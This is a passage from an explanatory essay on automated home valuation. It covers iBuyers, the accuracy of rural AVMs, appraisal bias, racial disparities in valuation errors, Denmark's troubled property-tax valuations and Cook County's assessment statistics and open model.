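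Opendoor has also begun to share the risk with sellers. Under a scheme called Cash Now, More Later, it puts less of its own money into each home at the start, and the owner can receive a further payment after the resale. The seller's total depends partly on what the next buyer pays, so Opendoor loses less if its first estimate was too high, but the owner gives up some of the certainty that made an instant offer attractive.

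At the end of September 2026, Opendoor owned about 7,600 homes, worth $2.57 billion on its books. At the third quarter's pace, selling them would take about eight months. The company has forecast another loss for the fourth quarter, but the sale prices of many of these homes won't be known until 2027.

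## Rural homes and majority-Black neighbourhoods

An iBuyer can refuse a home that is hard to value, but a mortgage lender needs a value for any home its customer wants to buy. A rural home may be old and have few recent sales nearby. Bogin and Shui (2019), in *Appraisal Accuracy and Automated Valuation Models in Rural Areas*, tested how well algorithms value such homes. Both worked for the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but the paper doesn't represent the agency's official view.

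### Six algorithms on rural homes

Bogin and Shui used the 420,370 appraisals of rural homes that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac collected for purchase loans submitted by lenders between late 2012 and early 2016. The average home sold for about $220,000 and was 32 years old, roughly twice the average age for all purchases in the database. Bogin and Shui fitted their models to a random four fifths of the records and kept the other 84,154 for testing.

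The models estimated the log of the sale price from 115 variables, including floor area, location, view and the appraiser's ratings of the home's condition and construction quality. The baseline was a hedonic regression. Ridge regression, lasso and elastic net are variants that shrink the estimated effects towards zero, so chance patterns in the data have less influence. The last two models were boosted trees and a random forest, which builds many decision trees separately, each from a random sample of the homes, and averages their estimates.

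| Model | Price variation explained | Typical error on log price | Variation explained with basic features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 72.2% | 0.297 | 48.7% |
| Hedonic regression | 68.0% | 0.319 | 47.1% |
| Lasso | 68.0% | 0.319 | 47.0% |
| Elastic net | 67.9% | 0.320 | 47.0% |
| Ridge regression | 67.6% | 0.321 | 46.9% |
| Boosted trees | 67.6% | 0.321 | 47.0% |

The random forest did best, but even its estimates were rough. If the errors followed a bell curve, a home it valued at $220,000 would sell for between $163,000 and $296,000 about two times in three. The hedonic regression's range would be $160,000 to $303,000. The forest took more than 48 hours to run on a small computer, while the regression took minutes. Bogin and Shui therefore recommend the regression to anyone short of computing power, though the forest's running time is less of an obstacle now.

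Boosting did no better than the regression here, although it did better in Cook County. Bogin and Shui's boosted trees explained only 67.5% of the variation among the homes they were fitted to, no more than among new homes. Boosted trees usually fit the data they were trained on noticeably better than new data, so training probably ended too early, which may be why they did not beat the regression.

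When Bogin and Shui added urban homes to the data used for fitting, the forest's score on the rural test homes rose from 72.2% to 89.9%, which looks too good. They attribute the rise to the larger sample, but every other model got slightly worse. The forest had explained 94.4% of the variation among homes used to fit it. If four fifths of the test homes had accidentally ended up in the new fitting data, its expected score would be 0.8 × 94.4% + 0.2 × 72.2%, or about 90%. A fresh random split of the rural records would produce that overlap. The match could be a coincidence, but the test needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the higher figure.

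The last column of the table shows how much the models depended on detailed data. No model explained even half of the variation when it had only the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and storeys, the home's age, the state and the year of sale. This test was harsh because it left out floor area and any location more precise than the state, both of which county records usually contain.

### Why appraisals rarely fall below the agreed price

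About a quarter of the rural appraisals were more than 5% above the contract price that the buyer and seller had already agreed, compared with 12.7% in urban areas. Appraisals below the contract price are rare everywhere. In a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Calem, Kenney and colleagues (2018) report that about 30% of appraisals exactly equalled the contract price and fewer than 10% fell below it.

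Lenders calculate the loan-to-value ratio using the contract price or the appraisal, whichever is lower, so a low appraisal is costly but a high one is harmless. If a buyer agrees to pay $200,000 and wants to borrow $160,000, the ratio is 80%. An appraisal of $215,000 leaves it unchanged. An appraisal of $190,000 raises it to 84%, and the buyer has to find another $8,000 in cash, pay a higher interest rate or persuade the seller to accept less. Bogin and Shui cite a finding that about 32% of low appraisals end with the sale falling through.

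Appraisers have wide discretion to avoid valuing a home below its contract price. They usually choose three to five comparable sales, adjust the prices for differences and decide how much weight to give each one. Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2019), in *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias*, found that the weights were the main source of bias and lifted an additional 23% of appraisals to the contract price or above. The bias was stronger when appraisers often worked with the same loan officer or estate agent.

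The best evidence that the contract price itself influences appraisers comes from homes appraised twice within six months, once by an appraiser who knew the price and once by one who didn't. In *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues found that appraisers who knew the price were more than twice as likely to value the home at or above it, and that their values were 4.2% to 8.3% higher on average. *Your Lender's Appraisal is Likely 4% Too High*, a Real Estate Decoded blog post about the research, reports that 93% of appraisals reached the contract price when the appraiser knew it, compared with 45% when the appraiser didn't. Rising prices between the two appraisals could explain part of the gap, but the appraisers who knew the price also described the same properties differently.

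Pressure to confirm the contract price explains why few appraisals are low, but not why so many rural ones are more than 5% above that price, since an appraisal equal to it would satisfy everyone. The high appraisals probably occur because rural appraisers have worse comparable sales. Suppose independent appraisals would scatter around the contract price in a bell curve, and appraisers raise the low ones to that price but leave the high ones alone. A rural share of one quarter then implies a standard deviation of 7.4%, and the urban share of 12.7% implies 4.4%. The difference may therefore come from rural appraisers being less certain, not from their being more willing to confirm the price.

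### Comparing appraisers with models

An appraiser usually knows the contract price, which normally becomes the sale price, while an AVM is not given it. Comparing how close their values come to the sale price would therefore measure access to the contract price more than skill. Appraisers would win easily, because nearly a third of their values match the sale price exactly, while Bogin and Shui's best model typically misses by about 30%.

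An appraisal can also change the sale price. If a seller cuts the price from $200,000 to $190,000 because the home was appraised at $190,000, the appraisal will appear perfectly accurate in the records. If the sale falls through instead, there is no sale price to compare with the low appraisal, so it is left out of the test.

Bogin and Shui's models may also have benefited from the contract price, because appraisers recorded many of the models' inputs. Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu, in *Attribute (Mis)Reporting and Appraisal Bias*, studied homes in 3.5 million loan applications and found that appraisers had reported at least one of seven features inconsistently for 98% of the homes. The errors were consistent with appraisers misreporting features to inflate values. If an appraiser gives a house a better condition rating to justify a high contract price, the rating provides the model with some information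 about that price. The models might therefore do worse on homes that don't yet have a contract price.

Refinancing allows a fairer comparison of appraisals and AVMs because there is no contract price for appraisers to copy, but there is also no new sale price to check the valuations against. *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages* (Krivorotov and Lacour-Little, 2020) describes the choice as a trade-off between noise and bias. If appraisals scatter by 10% around an average that is 6% too high, and AVM values scatter by 20% around the correct average, the typical error for a single house is √(10² + 6²), or about 12%, for the appraisal and 20% for the AVM. The appraisal is therefore the better guide to one house. Over 10,000 independent loans, however, the error in the AVM's average valuation shrinks to about 0.2%, while the error in the average appraisal stays at about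 6%.

Loan defaults are another possible test, because they are still unknown when the appraiser and the model value the home. Calem and colleagues found that appraisals seemed less informative about default risk than AVMs. *The Architecture of Trust* (2025) reports somewhat higher default rates on homes appraised at exactly the contract price. However, defaults take years to appear and depend on borrowers' incomes as well as home values.

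### AVM errors in Atlanta and Memphis

*Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models* (Zhu, Neal and Young, 2024) compared a commercial AVM's estimates with the prices of about 62,600 homes sold in 2018 in the Atlanta and Memphis areas. The estimates were too high or too low by an average of 36.3% in majority-Black neighbourhoods and 13.8% in majority-white ones.

In majority-Black neighbourhoods, the AVM's overestimates and underestimates of sale prices largely cancelled out, so it did not consistently undervalue homes. Its errors in dollars were smaller there than in majority-white neighbourhoods.

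To look for the causes of the gap, Zhu and colleagues fitted regressions that held more and more factors constant.

| Factors held constant | Remaining gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| County | 21.0 |
| Also the home's value | 4.8 |
| Also the variety of ages and values among nearby homes | 4.0 |
| Also income, number of households, turnover, distressed sales and gentrification | 3.6 |
| Also the home's exterior condition | 3.5 |

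The condition ratings came from CAPE Analytics, a company whose software grades roofs, yards and driveways from aerial photographs. The AVM's error was 4.35 points larger for a home in poor condition than for a similar one in good condition. But adding the ratings reduced the racial gap by only 0.1 points.

Zhu and colleagues then used machine learning to predict the size of the AVM's errors. Their boosted trees were still typically off by 40.4 percentage points, compared with 46.2 for the regression. When they relabelled every majority-Black neighbourhood as majority-white and changed nothing else, the average predicted error fell from 36.2% to 31.2%. They call this 5-point difference an upper bound on the racial disparity. For homes in poor condition, they first changed the condition rating to good. Relabelling the neighbourhood then lowered the predicted error by a further 3.4 points.

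Machine learning therefore didn't close the gap that the regression found. It is also an unreliable way to measure the gap, because relabelling creates combinations that are rare. Few cheap homes surrounded by foreclosures are in majority-white neighbourhoods, so the model has few examples to base its new prediction on.

### Separating the causes

A shortage of sales doesn't explain the gap in these two cities. About 8.8% of homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods sold each year, compared with 7.5% in majority-white ones, or roughly 200 sales a year in an average neighbourhood of either kind. But sales in majority-Black neighbourhoods were less useful as comparables. Home values there varied more, and 15.7% of sales were distressed, such as foreclosures, against 5.0% elsewhere. AVMs are also less accurate in neighbourhoods that are changing fast. Gentrification added about 2 points to the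 error, and tax values in Cook County were too high in 2023 where prices had risen fastest, according to *Fairness Drift* (2026).

Low prices account for most of the gap in percentage error between majority-Black and majority-white neighbourhoods. The average home sold for $127,756 in majority-Black neighbourhoods and $329,443 in majority-white ones, so an error of $30,000 is 23% of the first price and 9% of the second. The percentage error was 2.6 times as large in majority-Black neighbourhoods, the same ratio as between the two average prices.

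The percentage errors still matter. A mortgage is usually a share of the home's value, so a $30,000 overestimate exposes the lender to more risk on a cheaper home. The regression may also overstate the effect of low prices. It appears to use the sale price to control for home value, and the sale price is also used to calculate the percentage error. If a seller in a hurry accepts far too little, the low price itself makes the error large, even if the AVM is no worse at valuing cheap homes than expensive ones.

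A few very large errors can also dominate an average. If an AVM values a home at $80,000 and it sells for $20,000, the error is 300%. In majority-Black neighbourhoods the standard deviation of the errors was 58 points, so some of them must have been very large. The AVM vendor Veros found no link between the size of its model's errors and a neighbourhood's racial makeup, as reported in National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*. This may be partly because Veros compared median errors, which a few extreme cases barely affect. Veros also has a commercial interest in the result.

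Differences in exterior condition could explain only a small part of the gap. In majority-Black neighbourhoods 46% of homes were in poor condition, compared with 34% in majority-white ones. By the regression's estimates, the difference in ratings would add about 0.3 points to the average error. Interior condition could matter more, because aerial photographs don't show damp or an old kitchen. Zhu and colleagues used a national survey and found a fairly strong correlation, 0.67, between bad exteriors and bad interiors.

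Past discrimination is harder to detect because it may already be part of the sale price. Suppose a house sells for $200,000 but would sell for $250,000 if buyers ignored the race of its neighbours. An AVM that values it at $200,000 has no error when measured against the sale price. Zhu and colleagues therefore distinguish what a home will sell for from its "true value", and Smith and colleagues raise the same problem with using sale prices to judge tax assessments. This problem also complicates the nondiscrimination requirement in the US rule on valuation models, since an accurate model can reproduce a discriminatory price.

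Economists disagree about how large this effect is, and their estimates depend heavily on which differences between homes and neighbourhoods they hold constant. Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* defends an estimate that homes in Black neighbourhoods are undervalued by 23%. Critics reduced it to 16% by comparing neighbourhoods with similar incomes, and to 9% by also changing the other controls. Brookings replies that their method leaves out the poorest and richest neighbourhoods. *To Err Is Automated* estimates that prices in Atlanta's majority-Black neighbourhoods are 64.2% lower, other things equal.

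Zhu and colleagues suggest that historic racism could be a key factor in the remaining gap of 3.5 to 5 points. It may be, but the gap would also reflect anything else missing from their data, such as interior condition. Discrimination can also lower a home's price without causing any AVM error, so eliminating the gap in errors would not show that prices were fair.

More recent work has tested other models, but reliable ground truth is still hard to find. In *Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025) trained six machine-learning models on 232,057 homes in San Antonio and found varying degrees of racial and ethnic bias. But the models predicted yearly changes in the local appraisal district's valuations, not sale prices, so the study tests how well one set of estimates reproduces another. Only 5,893 of the homes were outside white-majority neighbourhoods,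 so the results on race are especially uncertain.

### Racial price differences when algorithms buy

Purchases by companies that rely on algorithms help show whether minority-owned homes sell for less because of discrimination or because of faults missing from the records. If the cause is missing faults, a company that ignores the owner's race and pays the normal price should lose money on these homes.

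Raymond (2025), in *The Market Effects of Algorithms*, examined 6.7 million home sales in Georgia, Tennessee and the Carolinas between 2009 and 2021. The algorithmic investors in the study were companies that bought houses to rent out, not iBuyers. They entered counties after property records went online, and eventually made about 2% of purchases. The price gap between similar minority-owned and white-owned homes in the same neighbourhood then shrank from 5.8% to 3.2%. The gap did not change significantly in counties that digitised their records but attracted no such investors.

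Raymond found no evidence that the investors earned lower margins on homes bought from minority owners. Accounting for exterior and interior photographs didn't remove the original gap. Photographs can miss defects such as a cracked foundation, but these results suggest that human buyers had been undervaluing the homes. Most of the improvement came from ordinary buyers paying more, probably because they now had to compete with the investors. Investors who relied on human judgement moved towards homes hard for an algorithm to value.

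A smaller price gap doesn't necessarily mean that minority owners receive more. Slaughter, Brown and Weber (2024), in *The Impact of iBuying is About More Than Just Racial Disparities*, studied about 50,000 sales from 2018 to 2023 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. They identified sellers' race from voter records and controlled for more than 50 features of the home and neighbourhood. Individual buyers paid white sellers about $36,000 more than Black sellers for similar homes, while the gap among iBuyers was only about $4,400. It was smaller mainly because iBuyers paid white sellers about $27,000 less than individuals did. Black sellers got about $4,400 more from iBuyers than from individuals, but this estimate is uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero.

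Adverse selection could produce the same pattern. If white-owned homes more often had good features missing from the records, such as a pool or a new kitchen, individual buyers would pay for them, but an iBuyer's model would not count them. The owners of the best homes would then refuse the iBuyer's offer, leaving it with the less valuable white-owned homes. When Slaughter and colleagues used the county's assessed values instead of the list of features, the gap among individual buyers fell from $36,000 to about $14,000. The assessments may include features that the list missed, but they may also be racially biased.

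In *Attenuating Racial Price Differentials in the Housing Market*, Cheng, Forman and Liu compared purchase prices across repeat sales of the same homes in Phoenix, Atlanta and four Texas metropolitan areas between 2004 and 2020. Black buyers paid 1% to 4% more than white buyers for comparable homes, but the difference largely disappeared when the seller was an iBuyer. Flippers did not consistently reduce the difference, and in Atlanta and Texas they charged Black buyers substantially more than white buyers.

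An iBuyer sets its asking price with the help of an AVM and often lets buyers tour the empty home alone, which gives the seller fewer chances to treat buyers differently. But when Cheng and colleagues separated the effect of buying from an iBuyer from the effect of iBuyers entering the area, buying from one had a significant effect only in Phoenix, while the effect of their entry appeared in all three markets. They interpret the entry effect as a sign that iBuyers made prices more transparent for everyone. However, other things also changed after iBuyers arrived, and comparing prices before and after can't fully separate the effects of those changes from the effect of iBuyers.

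## Property-tax valuations in Denmark and Cook County

A tax office has to value every property in its area, including those with no comparable sales. Zillow, by contrast, publishes no estimate for roughly one home in eight, and the iBuyers bought none of the homes that were hardest to price.

When a tax office values a house too high, the owner pays the extra tax, and the office may learn of the error only if the owner complains. Owners whose houses are valued too low have no reason to complain. Zillow, by contrast, took the loss itself when it paid too much for a house, and it found out when it resold the house.

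### Why Denmark stopped valuing homes

Danish homeowners pay one tax on the value of their home and another on the value of the land under it. In August 2013 the national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, criticised the valuations behind both taxes, partly because their quality had been falling for years, as a minister later told the Danish parliament, Folketinget. The government responded by suspending new valuations, according to another ministerial speech (Folketinget, *Samrådsspørgsmål A*, 2018). Holger K. Nielsen, then tax minister, said that too many errors had weakened trust in the system (Hvidtfeldt-Bøjlesen and Fyhn, *Ny måling*, 2026).

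During the long suspension, owners kept paying tax on old valuations, which fell well below market prices, according to the tax ministry, Skatteministeriet. Such a freeze favours owners where prices rise fastest.

The government also appointed an expert committee. The committee considered precise land valuation impossible and proposed giving up the separate land value, according to Brøns-Petersen (2024) in *Kan hårdknuden i ejendomsvurderingerne løses?*, a paper for the free-market think tank CEPOS. A broad majority in parliament nevertheless agreed in November 2016 on a new system that kept the land value.

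### How the new system values homes and land

The Danish system starts from the price per square metre in the area and adjusts it for differences between the home and comparable ones. Rigsrevisionen (2024) reports that the calculation uses about 100 factors, such as floor area, age and heating, and only data that software can retrieve from public registers. It therefore leaves out a public right of way across the garden unless the owner reports it. Software then checks each case against about 500 criteria for referral to a caseworker. The owner has four weeks to object to the data and 90 days to appeal after the final valuation arrives.

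Land is harder to value, because the plot under an existing house never sells on its own and few empty plots sell nearby. Skatteministeriet's *Statistiske metoder til vurdering af grunde under ejerboliger* (2018) describes a solution called the land-value curve. The ministry reasons that the same building should be worth about the same wherever it stands, so most of the difference in a standard house's price between two places must come from the land. The valuers estimate what a standard house would sell for at each location, then relate those prices by regression to actual sales of building plots, including houses that buyers bought to demolish. To value the land under any house, they look up the price of a standard house there, read the land value off the curve, and adjust it for things like size and a nearby forest or railway.

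The method uses a national relationship where local evidence is missing. This reasoning fails in the cheapest areas, where a new house may sell for less than it cost to build, which would make the land value negative. The ministry responds that a land value can't be negative, and notes that people buy building plots in these areas even though building there appears to lose them money.

For blocks of flats, too few plots sold to draw a curve at all. The 2018 plan was to work backwards:

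land value = value of all the flats if newly built − cost of building them, including the developer's return

A small error in the value of the flats causes a large error in the value of the land. If the flats would sell for DKK 50 million and cost DKK 40 million to build, the land is worth DKK 10 million. If the valuers overestimate the flats by 5%, or DKK 2.5 million, they overestimate the land by 25%. Skatteministeriet's *SAU Alm.del*, an answer to a parliamentary question, confirms that by 2023 the law instead required valuers to take the land value of flats from the curve for single-family houses. The question was whether anyone could tell if that curve suits blocks of flats, since the values it estimates can't be observed.

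Denmark also bases commercial land values on home prices. *Ejendomsbranchens ønsker til justering af erhvervsvurderingerne* (2024), by the property industry association EjendomDanmark, describes how the authorities dropped a separate commercial model in 2021, saying they had too few data to value 300,000 commercial plots. They now multiply local home prices by a scaling factor. EjendomDanmark argues that they should use commercial sales wherever there are enough, and weaker evidence only elsewhere. Its members pay these taxes, but the argument is sound, because using one fallback nationwide discards good evidence from cities just because villages have too few sales.

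### Late and over budget

The project began in 2015 with a budget of DKK 96 million, which covered only part of the work. By 2021 Rigsrevisionen put the planned cost at DKK 3.6 billion or more, and parliament's public auditors sharply criticised the ministry for having neither a budget nor a timetable for finishing. The ministry closed the project in June 2025, eight years late, at a cost of DKK 4.9 billion, or about €660 million, according to Rigsrevisionen (2025). The system still lacked functions for commercial, forest and farm property and for revaluing some rebuilt homes, and software errors had accumulated during 2025.

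The auditors reached no conclusion about the accuracy of the valuations in either of these follow-ups. In February 2024 they said it was too early to judge because the final valuations didn't exist yet, and the 2025 memorandum covered the management of the IT project but not the quality of the valuations.

### The preliminary valuations of 2023

Denmark's new property tax law took effect in January 2024 and needed new valuations. The final ones weren't ready, so parliament let the tax start with preliminary valuations. The valuation agency, Vurderingsstyrelsen, published these on September 12, 2023. Software had calculated them, and no caseworker had looked at unusual homes.

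The Danish broadcaster DR compared the valuations with the prices of about 82,000 properties sold between July 2021 and June 2022. The local outlet Nordsøposten reported that more than a third of the valuations were over 20% too high or too low, which is the tax authorities' threshold for a skewed valuation. In Vrå, a small town in northern Jutland, the share was 75%, though a town that size has few sales. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and a third of them exceed 20%, the median absolute percentage error is about 14%. That is about twice the Zestimate's published 7.20% for off-market homes, but Zillow leaves out many of the homes it finds hardest to value.

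Many of the worst errors could be found without sale prices. A home's total value includes its land, so the land should not be valued above the total. The agency reviewed the 100 most skewed cases where it was and found that most came from misread planning rules or wrong data, according to a status report published by Folketinget.

Owners found another error by comparing their homes with their neighbours'. Ambrosius (2026) writes in *Boligskat-skandalen vokser* that new houses in expensive districts were valued at millions of kroner more than large, well-kept older villas nearby. One new house in Gentofte, a wealthy municipality north of Copenhagen, had a preliminary value of DKK 22.4 million. When the newspaper B.T. asked about such cases on September 25, 2023, the agency's press office said nothing was wrong. The next day the agency acknowledged that new houses in expensive areas might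 have received relatively high values. A year later it valued the Gentofte house at DKK 15 million.

A model that adds the same percentage for newness everywhere would produce this pattern. A 30% premium would add DKK 600,000 to a DKK 2 million house in a provincial town, which a buyer might well pay to avoid replacing the roof and windows. It would add DKK 4.5 million to a DKK 15 million house in Gentofte, even though most of the price there is for the land, which isn't worth more because the house is new. Ambrosius doesn't give the exact cause, but reports that the agency fixed the problem by sorting municipalities into groups so that the model took more account of local conditions.

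Danish law taxes owners on only 80% of their home's valuation, which gives them some protection against overvaluation. An owner whose home is valued 25% too high pays tax on exactly what it is worth, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. But a neighbour whose equally valuable home is valued correctly gets the same discount, so the first owner's tax base is still 25% larger.

### The apartment error of 2026

The agency didn't add the municipality groups to its 2022 model for flats, so about 100,000 flats received faulty final valuations. About 20,000 of them were off by more than 20%, and the values were typically too low. Ambrosius reports that the agency discovered the mistake in the spring of 2026 and stopped sending out the remaining 200,000 or so valuations. DR broke the story on September 7.

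The 100,000 flats are about a third of all owner-occupied flats in Denmark (Elmelund 2026, *100.000 ejendomsvurderinger lavet forkert*). The 200,000 on hold are the rest. So the fault seems to have affected essentially every final flat valuation the agency had sent, and the number of owners involved depended mainly on when the agency stopped sending them.

The agency's director, Anne-Sofie Jensen, had described final valuations as much better than preliminary ones because staff check them by hand. The checks evidently didn't stop this error. Manual checks and screening rules are meant to catch odd cases, but if a model undervalues all the flats in a district, none of them stands out. Comparing valuations with sale prices in each municipality would be a better test. The market for flats in the larger Danish cities isn't thin, so the agency should have had enough sale prices to do this there.

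The two errors also surfaced at different speeds. Owners of overvalued new houses complained to a newspaper within two weeks. The low valuations of flats reduced the tax bills of most of those affected, and the agency found that error itself.

On December 2, 2026, the agency announced a remedy, reported in B.T.'s *100.000 ejerlejligheder kan ende med ny ejendomsvurdering* (2026). It will automatically adjust one in three of the affected valuations, those it expects to change by more than 20% or by at least DKK 300,000. The other owners can ask for a new valuation. Most of them presumably have a value that is too low, so asking would raise their tax. Those who ask will mostly be owners whose values are too high, so the errors that remain after the corrections will lean even further towards undervaluation.

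Other parts of the system were still changing. In September the tax minister, Jakob Engel-Schmidt, set up a unit to help owners with wrong valuations and proposed letting them get a second opinion, perhaps from a local estate agent (B.T., *Ny vurderingsenhed skal hjælpe klemte boligejere*, 2026). An agent's opinion isn't a sale price either, but an agent can see defects such as damp in the cellar. In November the minister said the agency must correct its mistakes whatever their size (B.T., *Skatteminister vil tvinge styrelse til at rette fejl i vurderinger*, 2026), and the agency changed its practice at once. Until then it had been turning owners away, contrary to its own legal guidance (Ambrosius, *Boligejere fik lang næse*, 2026).

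The final 2022 valuations, once due in early 2025, are still incomplete. In *Ny forsinkelse truer tusindvis af boligejere*, Ambrosius (2026) expected thousands of owners to go without theirs until at least 2027. Meanwhile, the government has again proposed adjusting existing valuations by an index. Dansk Ejendomsmæglerforening, the estate agents' association, called this the least bad option in *Høring over forslag til lov om ændring af ejendomsskatteloven* (2026). An index keeps the general level up to date but preserves the errors in individual valuations. In an October 2026 poll, two in three Danes said they didn't trust the valuations.

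### Cheap and expensive homes in Cook County

A Chicago Tribune investigation showed in 2017 that the Cook County assessor, Joseph Berrios, tended to value cheap homes at a higher share of their sale price than expensive ones. In 2018, a review by the Civic Consulting Alliance, a Chicago non-profit, concluded that the county's residential assessments were more variable and more regressive than professional standards allow. Under regressive assessments, owners of cheaper homes pay tax at a higher rate. Berrios lost the 2018 primary election to Fritz Kaegi, who promised to reform the office.

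The pattern of errors matters more than the general level of valuations because local governments in Illinois decide how much money to raise, then divide the sum among owners according to their tax values. Overvaluing every home by 10% would change nobody's share, but if the assessor overvalues only the cheap ones, their owners pay part of the tax that the others owe.

Assessors measure this with a ratio study, which divides the tax value of each recently sold home by its sale price. In the following example, five homes together owe $15,000 in property tax. If their tax values were correct, each owner would pay 1% of their home's sale price.

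| Sale price | Tax value | Ratio | Tax | Tax as share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $115,000 | 1.15 | $1,233 | 1.23% |
| $150,000 | $156,000 | 1.04 | $1,673 | 1.12% |
| $250,000 | $250,000 | 1.00 | $2,680 | 1.07% |
| $400,000 | $368,000 | 0.92 | $3,946 | 0.99% |
| $600,000 | $510,000 | 0.85 | $5,468 | 0.91% |

The coefficient of dispersion (COD) measures the spread of the ratios as their average distance from the median, as a percentage of the median. The median here is 1.00 and the distances are 0.15, 0.04, 0, 0.08 and 0.15, so the COD is 8.4%. The IAAO, the assessors' professional body, accepts up to 15% for older and more varied homes, so this assessor meets that standard.

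The price-related differential (PRD) shows whether the ratios depend on price. It is the plain average of the ratios divided by the ratio of total tax value to total price. The plain average is 0.992. Total tax value is $1,399,000 and total price is $1,500,000, which gives a ratio of 0.933, lower because the expensive homes count for more. The PRD is 0.992/0.933, or 1.06. A PRD above 1 suggests that the assessor undervalues expensive homes relative to cheap ones. The IAAO's upper limit is 1.03, so the same assessor fails on this measure.

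A third measure, the coefficient of price-related bias (PRB), uses a regression to estimate how much the ratio changes each time a home's value doubles. In the example it is −0.12, meaning the ratio falls by about 12% per doubling. The IAAO prefers a figure between −0.05 and 0.05.

### How much of the inequality is noise in the prices

These statistics treat the sale price as the true value, but a price depends partly on luck. Two identical houses might each be worth $300,000 and be valued for tax at exactly that. One seller is in a hurry and accepts $270,000, while the other finds two eager bidders and gets $330,000. The ratios of valuation to price are then 1.11 and 0.91. The assessor has made no mistake, but the house that sold for less looks overvalued and the other looks undervalued. In 1982, the economists Levis Kochin and Richard Parks raised this objection to studies of assessment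 fairness.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose every tax value is exactly right, and the log of each price scatters around the log of the true value in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In a large sample,

PRD = e^(σ²)

With a scatter of 10%, the PRD is 1.01, which is harmless. It reaches the IAAO's limit of 1.03 at a scatter of about 17%, and the 1.06 in the example would require about 25%.

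But luck on that scale would also spread the ratios widely, giving a COD of about 20%. So luck in the prices alone can't explain a PRD of 1.06 and a COD of only 8.4% in a large sample. Where both figures are high, the objection is harder to dismiss. In Cook County, the boosted trees that Acevedo Villena and colleagues tested had a typical error on log prices of 0.289. If all of that error were luck, even a perfect assessor would have a PRD of about 1.09.

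ε surely isn't all luck, because it also contains real differences between houses that the data leave out. If a house sells for little because its foundation is cracked, the price is right and the tax value is too high. An assessor without that information will overvalue the worse houses and undervalue the better ones, so the tax will be regressive in fact as well as in the statistics. The argument therefore depends on how much of ε is luck and how much is missing information, which can't be determined from one sale per house.

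Two sales of the same house can help, because a lasting defect such as a damp cellar usually lowers both prices, while a hurried seller lowers only one. An analyst can sort homes into cheap and expensive by the earlier price, updated to today's price level, and calculate the ratios from the later one. Luck in the two prices is unrelated, so most of the false pattern disappears. But the test needs homes that have sold twice without major alterations, and a thin market has few of those.

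The PRB deals with the problem more simply. It sorts homes by the average of the sale price and the tax value, after dividing the tax value by the median ratio. This roughly halves the distortion if the tax values are exact. If tax values and prices are equally noisy, the two distortions cancel out, but an analyst seldom knows which case is closer to the truth.

### Sales chasing

Like any test of an AVM, a ratio study covers only homes that sold. The assessor knows which homes those are and can change their tax values to match the sale prices while leaving similar unsold homes alone, a practice called sales chasing.

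Suppose a neighbourhood has 1,000 identical houses, each worth $300,000. The assessor values half of them at $240,000 and half at $360,000, so every value is wrong by 20%. During the year 50 houses sell, half from each group, and the assessor resets those 50 to $300,000. A ratio study of the 50 sales then gives a COD of zero and a PRD of 1, both perfect scores, although the other 950 values are still wrong by 20%. If the neighbourhood owes $3 million in tax, the owners of the sold houses each pay the correct $3,000, while their neighbours pay either $2,400 or $3,600.

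An outsider can expose this by comparing how much the assessor changed the values of sold and unsold homes. Here the values of the sold homes changed by an average of 20%, up or down, and those of the unsold homes didn't change. Another way is to freeze the values and test them on later sales. If the next 50 sales come at random from the 1,000 houses, the COD should be about 19%.

Sales chasing can happen without bad intentions. In Denmark, a sale price far from the automatic valuation is one of the reasons a home may be sent to a caseworker. This is sensible for the home itself, since the price may reveal a fault in the data. The law defines the valuation as the expected price in a free sale, which may differ from the home's actual sale price. But if caseworkers correct the sold homes and not similar unsold homes nearby, comparing final valuations with the same sales will make the whole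 system look more accurate than it is. DR avoided this problem in 2023 because caseworkers had not yet reviewed any of the preliminary valuations.

An assessor who uses a flexible model can chase sales unintentionally. Bogin and Shui's random forest, for example, predicted prices far more accurately for the rural homes used to fit it than for other rural homes. If an assessor fitted such a model to last year's sales and then ran the ratio study on the same sales, the results would be misleadingly good, because the model would have partly memorised the prices.

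### Cook County's open model

Kaegi's office replaced the old linear regression with LightGBM, a program for fitting boosted trees, and has used it since 2020. It values 1.5 million homes, together worth more than $400 billion, according to *Open Source Property Assessment* (Jardine and Snow, 2023), a talk by two of the office's data specialists. The main residential model doesn't cover vacant land or condominiums, according to a copy of its documentation on the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms.

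The Cook County Assessor's Office also publishes its model's code and the data needed to run it. It says that under earlier assessors, outsiders could get the models only through freedom-of-information requests or a court order. Publishing them is a bigger change than the new algorithm, because critics can now fit the model to sales before a chosen date and test its accuracy on later ones. Danish owners can see which comparable homes the agency used for their own valuation, but that wouldn't have shown them that the model used for all flats lacked a correction.

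Jardine and Snow say that accuracy and fairness have improved significantly over time. The claim is plausible, though they built the model themselves. Noise in sale prices is a weak objection, since sellers were presumably in a hurry about as often before 2018 as after. A stronger objection would be that the model was tested on the same sales used to fit it, but anyone can use the public code to rule that out.

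Outside research suggests that the algorithm can account for only part of any improvement. On later Cook County sales, Acevedo Villena and colleagues' boosted trees were only moderately more accurate than their linear regression. If the median ratio was close to 1, the trees' average error of 21.2% corresponds to a COD of about 21%, still above the IAAO's 15% limit. The assessor's models may be more accurate than these research models. A model can also value cheap and expensive homes more evenly and still be biased between neighbourhoods. *Fairness Drift* found such a pattern in Cook County, with homes overvalued in the neighbourhoods where prices had risen fastest.

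The model's estimates also differ somewhat from the values owners are taxed on. The office mails out the model's values "with some adjustments", according to a speaker in the transcript of Posit's talk *Open Source Property Assessment* (2023), and owners can then appeal. If owners of expensive homes appeal more often or hire better lawyers, the final tax values can be regressive even when the model's estimates are not. Showing which stage causes the inequality therefore requires two ratio studies of the county, one using the model's estimates and one using the values after appeals.

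## Paintings at auction

An assessor can compare a house with its neighbours, but every painting is unique. Two works of the same size by the same artist may differ greatly in price because of their condition or provenance (the record of who has owned them).

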